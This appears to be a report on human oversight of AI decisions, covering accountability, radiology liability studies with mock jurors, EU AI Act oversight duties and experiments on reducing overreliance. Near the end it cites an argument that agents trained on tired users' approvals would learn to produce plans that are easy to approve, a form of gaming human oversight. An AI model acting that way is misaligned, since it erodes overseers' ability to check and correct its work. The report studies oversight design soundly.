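Companies largely settle who is responsible for a decision before anything goes wrong, when they decide what the AI will do and who will approve its work. Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. One software engineer, who was comfortable with a model that only made suggestions, said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." A user-experience researcher said that once a model starts to feel like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".

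Some interviewees found it useful to brainstorm with a model as they would with another engineer, because the ideas were provisional and a person still made the final judgement. They became hesitant when the model contributed to the decision itself.

Teams dealt with this by narrowing the model's task or adding reviews. If they still could not make its role clear, they often abandoned the plan, even when they thought the model would improve performance. An AI engineer recalled that the breakthrough on one project came from clarifying the model's role rather than improving the model.

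These interviews show how practitioners reason while they design a system, but not who took the blame when one failed. Some teams restructured the work so that people stayed "visibly in control". This solution could make misplaced blame more likely, because a person can be visibly in control without having the time or information to change anything.

In 2015, Tesla proposed a feature that would let a car change lanes by itself once the driver had used the turn signal to "sign off" on the manoeuvre. The signal would show that the driver had approved the lane change, but not that they had looked in the mirror. An officer's click on "agree" is equally weak evidence that she read the file.

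### Radiologists and mock jurors

In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI's mistake, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how 1,334 American adults would judge such cases as potential jurors. About half read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the rest read about one who missed lung cancer. In every version, the patient or the patient's family sued. Participants answered a single question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Those who said no sided with the patient.

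The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, an AI either found the abnormality that the radiologist missed or missed it too, and some participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the results from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

| Version | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
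|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worst when they missed something the AI had found. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding with the patient was then about 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was about six points lower than with no AI, but that difference could be due to chance, so the AI's miss gave the radiologist no clear protection.

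The AI was a much better excuse when participants knew that it seldom missed anything. Only 34 per cent then sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case, compared with 56 per cent when no AI was used. With about 130 people in each group, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false also removed the penalty for disagreeing with it. In the lung-cancer case, the error rates shifted opinion in the same direction, but by only about six or seven points, which could easily be due to chance.

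In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes errors. This explains the effect of the false alarms well, but it is less convincing for the 1 per cent error rate, which makes an AI sound very good. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such an accurate system missed a bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

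The same team later tested whether the order of work mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 people (75 per cent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist looked at the scan both before and after the warning, 74 of 140 (53 per cent) did. The experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of first looking without the AI.

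### What this means for a doctor who disagrees

Suppose a radiologist rejects 20 of an AI's warnings in a year, 16 of them correctly and four wrongly. This is excellent work by the earlier standard for beating the AI, because she overruled far more bad recommendations than good ones. But the 16 patients she spared from unnecessary tests have no reason to sue, while any of the four whose condition she missed might, and her disagreement with the AI would then count against her in court.

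If she wants to avoid lawsuits, she will be tempted to accept all 20 warnings. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked with Bernstein on both experiments, says that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, and that patients then go through anxiety and extra tests as a result. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, which also suggested that following an AI is legally safer than doctors tend to think, even when it recommends nonstandard treatment.

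However, the radiology experiments tested only missed findings. Doctors who accept a false warning of a brain bleed could also harm a patient, for example by withholding a clot-dissolving drug the patient needs. Jurors might judge that mistake just as harshly.

Real trials also differ from these experiments because jurors hear expert witnesses, discuss the case with one another and receive far more detail than a short story contains. The percentages describe individual opinions, so 73 per cent of people siding with the patient does not mean that a patient would win 73 per cent of cases. Participants judged only whether the radiologist met the duty of care, not whether the failure caused the harm.

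### What EU law asks of the human overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets out what a person overseeing an AI should be able to do. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing loan applications, according to Euronews (2025).

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to INNOQ's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, intervene in its operation and override it. The text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also names automation bias, and requires developers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of it.

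Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. Authority matters most for the loan officer. If her bank disciplines staff who override the software, she seems to lack the authority the law requires, however well she understands the program.

These articles place the duties on the developer and the organisation rather than on the overseer personally, so it is harder for either of them to claim that her signature settles who is responsible. An investigator could ask whether the screen showed her the software's limitations and whether she had real power to reject its advice.

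The provision on automation bias is weaker than it may sound, because knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it. The estate agents who denied that a listed price had influenced them might well have agreed that such an influence exists. The law requires developers to make awareness possible, but it does not limit how often overseers may follow wrong recommendations.

The oversight duties do not apply yet either. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before they were due to begin, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates.

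| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing loan applications | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

These duties may never apply to older systems. If a vendor puts lending software on the EU market in November 2027, the new requirements will apply to it only if someone substantially modifies it after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank could keep using the older software, and the Act's high-risk rules would not require the bank to give the loan officer authority to overrule the software.

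## Working procedures that improve checking and keep responsibility clear

A bank can give its loan officer a better chance of catching errors without waiting for the AI Act. It can change when she sees the software's recommendation, what appears beside it, who works with her and what she records before she signs. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mostly on online volunteers, and nearly all of them take extra time.

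### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps, for example checklists. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried three such steps with AI advice. People had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

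| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with a forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced steps cut overreliance by a quarter, but people still did far worse on the pictures the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forced steps must have led people to make more mistakes on the pictures the AI got right. By a rough calculation from the table, people with ordinary explanations were right on about 72 per cent of those pictures, compared with 67 per cent for people with a forced step.

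People also found the system more complex with a forced step. Their ratings would be a poor way to choose a design, because those who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. That is true of the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, but people who enjoy hard thinking and those who don't improved by a similar amount at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

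With language models, too, people often rely too much on advice even when they answer first. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was deliberately wrong half the time, and answered again. With ordinary advice, people who had first disagreed with a wrong answer still switched to it 56 per cent of the time.

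Three other groups saw altered advice. One version added a reminder to verify it, another highlighted in red the words the model had been less sure of, and the third argued for an answer without stating it. (Relative self-reliance here also counts cases where the person's first answer was wrong.)

| Advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
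| With uncertain words in red | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between the two rates, and it took people little extra time. But none of the versions made final answers significantly more accurate. The reminder also did not clearly improve that balance in a second task, estimating how many objects were in a photograph. People may also learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer. Leaving the answer unstated nearly doubled the share of time people spent on the advice in the estimation task, and some discarded good advice instead of working out what it implied.

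Forced questions about an AI agent's plan have produced even weaker results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. One prompt asked what the plan assumed, and another asked what would happen if a key step changed. The "assumptions" prompt reduced overreliance more than the "what if" prompt, but not significantly more than having no prompt, although the abstract presents it as the most effective. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, feedback was less likely to be accurate with the "assumptions" prompt than with none.

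### When there is no time to think first

Working alone first also takes time that people may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some untrustworthy or irrelevant, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. People could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, throughout, for the last third, or never. The table shows their average essay scores, which depended mainly on how many valid arguments they made.

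| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, they did better if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it near the end. When they had 30 minutes, those who got it near the end did better, although no two of the four groups differed significantly at that length. The reversal is still well supported, because the effect of timing clearly depended on how long people had.

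Getting the chatbot late did not raise people's scores above those of people who worked alone, but it made their essays less one-sided. People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes remembered less of the documents than people who never had it, which would matter to anyone who has to explain the decision later.

An officer with ninety seconds per file may therefore gain nothing from a rule that she must decide first, unless the bank also gives her more time. However, the experiment measured the quality of people's arguments, not whether they caught mistakes. In their own testing, Zhi and colleagues never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document.

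### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

The order of opinions made less difference to doctors. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 set up as a collaborator. In the AI-first group, doctors read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the AI-second group, they first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted their answers into the system and revised or kept them. The system could also list where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

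| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90 per cent for the AI alone, which is close to its median score.)

Both orders produced augmentation but not synergy. The three-point gap between them could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

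The scores for "ordinary resources" come from the AI-second group's first answers, so those doctors may have improved partly by looking at each case again. That cannot explain the AI-first group's results, because those doctors answered only once. In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The doctor's answers also influenced the AI, even though it had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had answered first. A second opinion that repeats the first is a poor check, so a hospital that wants doctors to answer first should probably withhold their answers from the AI until it has given its own. The trial did not test that arrangement.

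AI-second cases took roughly eleven and a half minutes on average, compared with ten and a half for AI-first cases, though the difference was not significant. Working in this order gives the hospital a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's output. The record may protect the doctor, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had examined a scan both before and after the AI's warning. A hospital could reasonably choose the AI-second order to obtain this record, even if AI-first leads to slightly better decisions.

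Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for much of the gain, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant improvement. But 32 per cent of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with about 8 per cent in theirs, so experience may explain part of the difference. They describe their trial as exploratory, since doctors seeing real patients are not given a page of selected facts. The paper's title uses the word "teammate", but the trial did not test the effect of that word.

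### A colleague who sees the same AI

Another person can also discourage someone from copying an AI's answer. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) studied ten pairs of computer science students who already knew each other. Each student spent 17 minutes on a programming problem in each of three arrangements.

| | Alone with an AI | With a partner, separate AIs | With a partner, one shared AI |
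|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by the AI | 23.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions before using them (out of 7) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Subtasks completed, out of three | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Students felt much more responsible when their partner could see what they asked the AI and what it answered. One said he didn't want to look reliant on AI in front of another person. But the share of AI-written code fell just as much when each partner had a private AI, so feeling more responsible cannot be the main reason for the fall. Students with a partner talked far more and explained their reasoning, which may have left less for the AI to do.

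Working with a partner did not always help. One pair, who spoke little, still took 56 per cent of their code from the AI. The 23.1 per cent figure for students working alone is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4 to 67 per cent.

The main drawback of working in pairs is the extra labour. Two people together completed slightly fewer subtasks than one person alone, so each subtask took more than twice as many working hours. That may be worthwhile in a course where the aim is to learn, but a bank would be paying two officers to read one file. The study also did not measure whether pairs caught more of the AI's mistakes, and social loafing could cancel any benefit.

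### Explanations, sources and displayed confidence

An explanation helps people find errors only if it makes checks more likely to reveal them or easier to do. A fluent paragraph about an applicant's "risk profile" gives a loan officer nothing to compare with the lending software's refusal, but if the software marks the line of the tax return behind the refusal, she can compare the two in seconds.

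Experiments with language models broadly fit this account. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation could also reduce overreliance if people noticed them. When Chen and colleagues had their fictional AI contradict itself, people became less confident but no more accurate.

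A source helps people check an AI's answer only if it exists and someone reads it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) warns that AI can fabricate sources, and reports research in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to understand. Another approach is to give only part of the explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

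Most of this research concerns choices with a right answer. Gao and colleagues point out that much less of it covers work such as writing, where people want help without constant interruption. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in medicine or law may put up with interruptions, but that ordinary users tend to abandon systems that demand effort.

Showing an AI's confidence can also make people reject good advice. In the experiment with law-school questions, where half of the advice was wrong, red highlighting raised relative self-reliance by 18 points but seemed to lower relative AI reliance by 14. The same changes would be harmful in the earlier loan example, where the software alone was right on 27 of 100 applications and the officer alone on seven.

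| Change, per 100 applications | From following good advice more or less often | From rejecting bad advice more often | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain words in red | −3.8 | +1.3 | −2.5 |
| Reminder to verify | +1.4 | +0.8 | +2.2 |

The changes in relative AI reliance were not statistically significant, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. The more accurate the software is relative to the officer, the more a bank loses from a display that makes her doubt all its advice. Before showing confidence figures, a bank can use past applications to check whether they are lower when the software is wrong.

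### Named owners and review standards

Many organisations would start by naming an owner for each decision and setting a standard for review, but there is much less evidence for these measures than for forced steps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend many such rules, drawn from research on automation and human attention, but do not test them. The table applies some of them to the bank and adds a likely drawback of each.

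| Recommendation | At the bank | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assign the role by expertise | Someone who understands self-employed accounts reviews those files | Few officers may qualify |
| Separate the roles | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the AI's output | Extra staff |
| Change the incentives | Managers stop rewarding files cleared per hour | Fewer files cleared |
| Add a second reviewer | Another officer checks decisions with serious consequences | The first may check less |
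| Keep skills in practice | Officers decide some files without the software | Slower work |
| Plant known errors | The bank inserts wrong recommendations and counts how many officers catch | Surveillance of staff |

Some indirect evidence supports changing incentives, since people rejected wrong answers about films slightly more often when money was at stake. No comparable experiment shows that people check a decision better when they are named as its owner. Naming an owner settles who has to explain the decision, but an owner who lacks the time, information or authority to overrule the software could easily become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little control over.

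A review standard could require the officer to record her own decision before seeing the recommendation, open the tax returns, and give a reason whether she agrees or disagrees. Researchers have tested mainly the first of these requirements. Mitchell and colleagues note that the record also lets someone examine the decision later.

Planting errors for staff to find would show whether a standard works. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend doing this and tracking how often people verify an AI's output. A bank would need many planted errors to judge one officer fairly. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent, and even with 100 planted errors the margin would be about ten points either way. The results are more useful for comparing procedures across a department. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such data in performance reviews,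 and that people may start working to the measure instead of checking well. The bank must also remove every planted error before it reaches an applicant.

### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent produces more plans, messages and requests for approval than anyone can follow, so its user starts approving them without much attention. The agent also does the work that used to maintain the user's skills. When something unusual goes wrong, the user who has to step in is out of practice and has lost track of what the agent was doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

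They also describe a possible feedback loop, which makes them doubt that training AI on people's preferences will make oversight unnecessary. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to produce plans that are easy to approve.

Evidence of declining skill is still limited. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* describes an experiment in which people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some used GPT-5's ready-made solutions for the first 12, then lost access without warning. On the last three, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout. However, those who worked alone had just practised on 12 problems, so the difference may reflect missed practice more than a loss of skill. The pilots of Flight 447, who had little practice at manual flying, are a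 more worrying example, but a single accident cannot show how common the problem is.

The best objection to the argument is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

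The reply has some merit, because nobody has followed overseers of AI agents for long enough to show a lasting decline. But adaptation depends on feedback. Someone who clicks on a useless search result finds out at once, while an officer who approves a wrongful refusal may never learn of the mistake. An employer can provide some of that feedback through audits and planted errors, which keep working even when the overseer is too tired to judge well.
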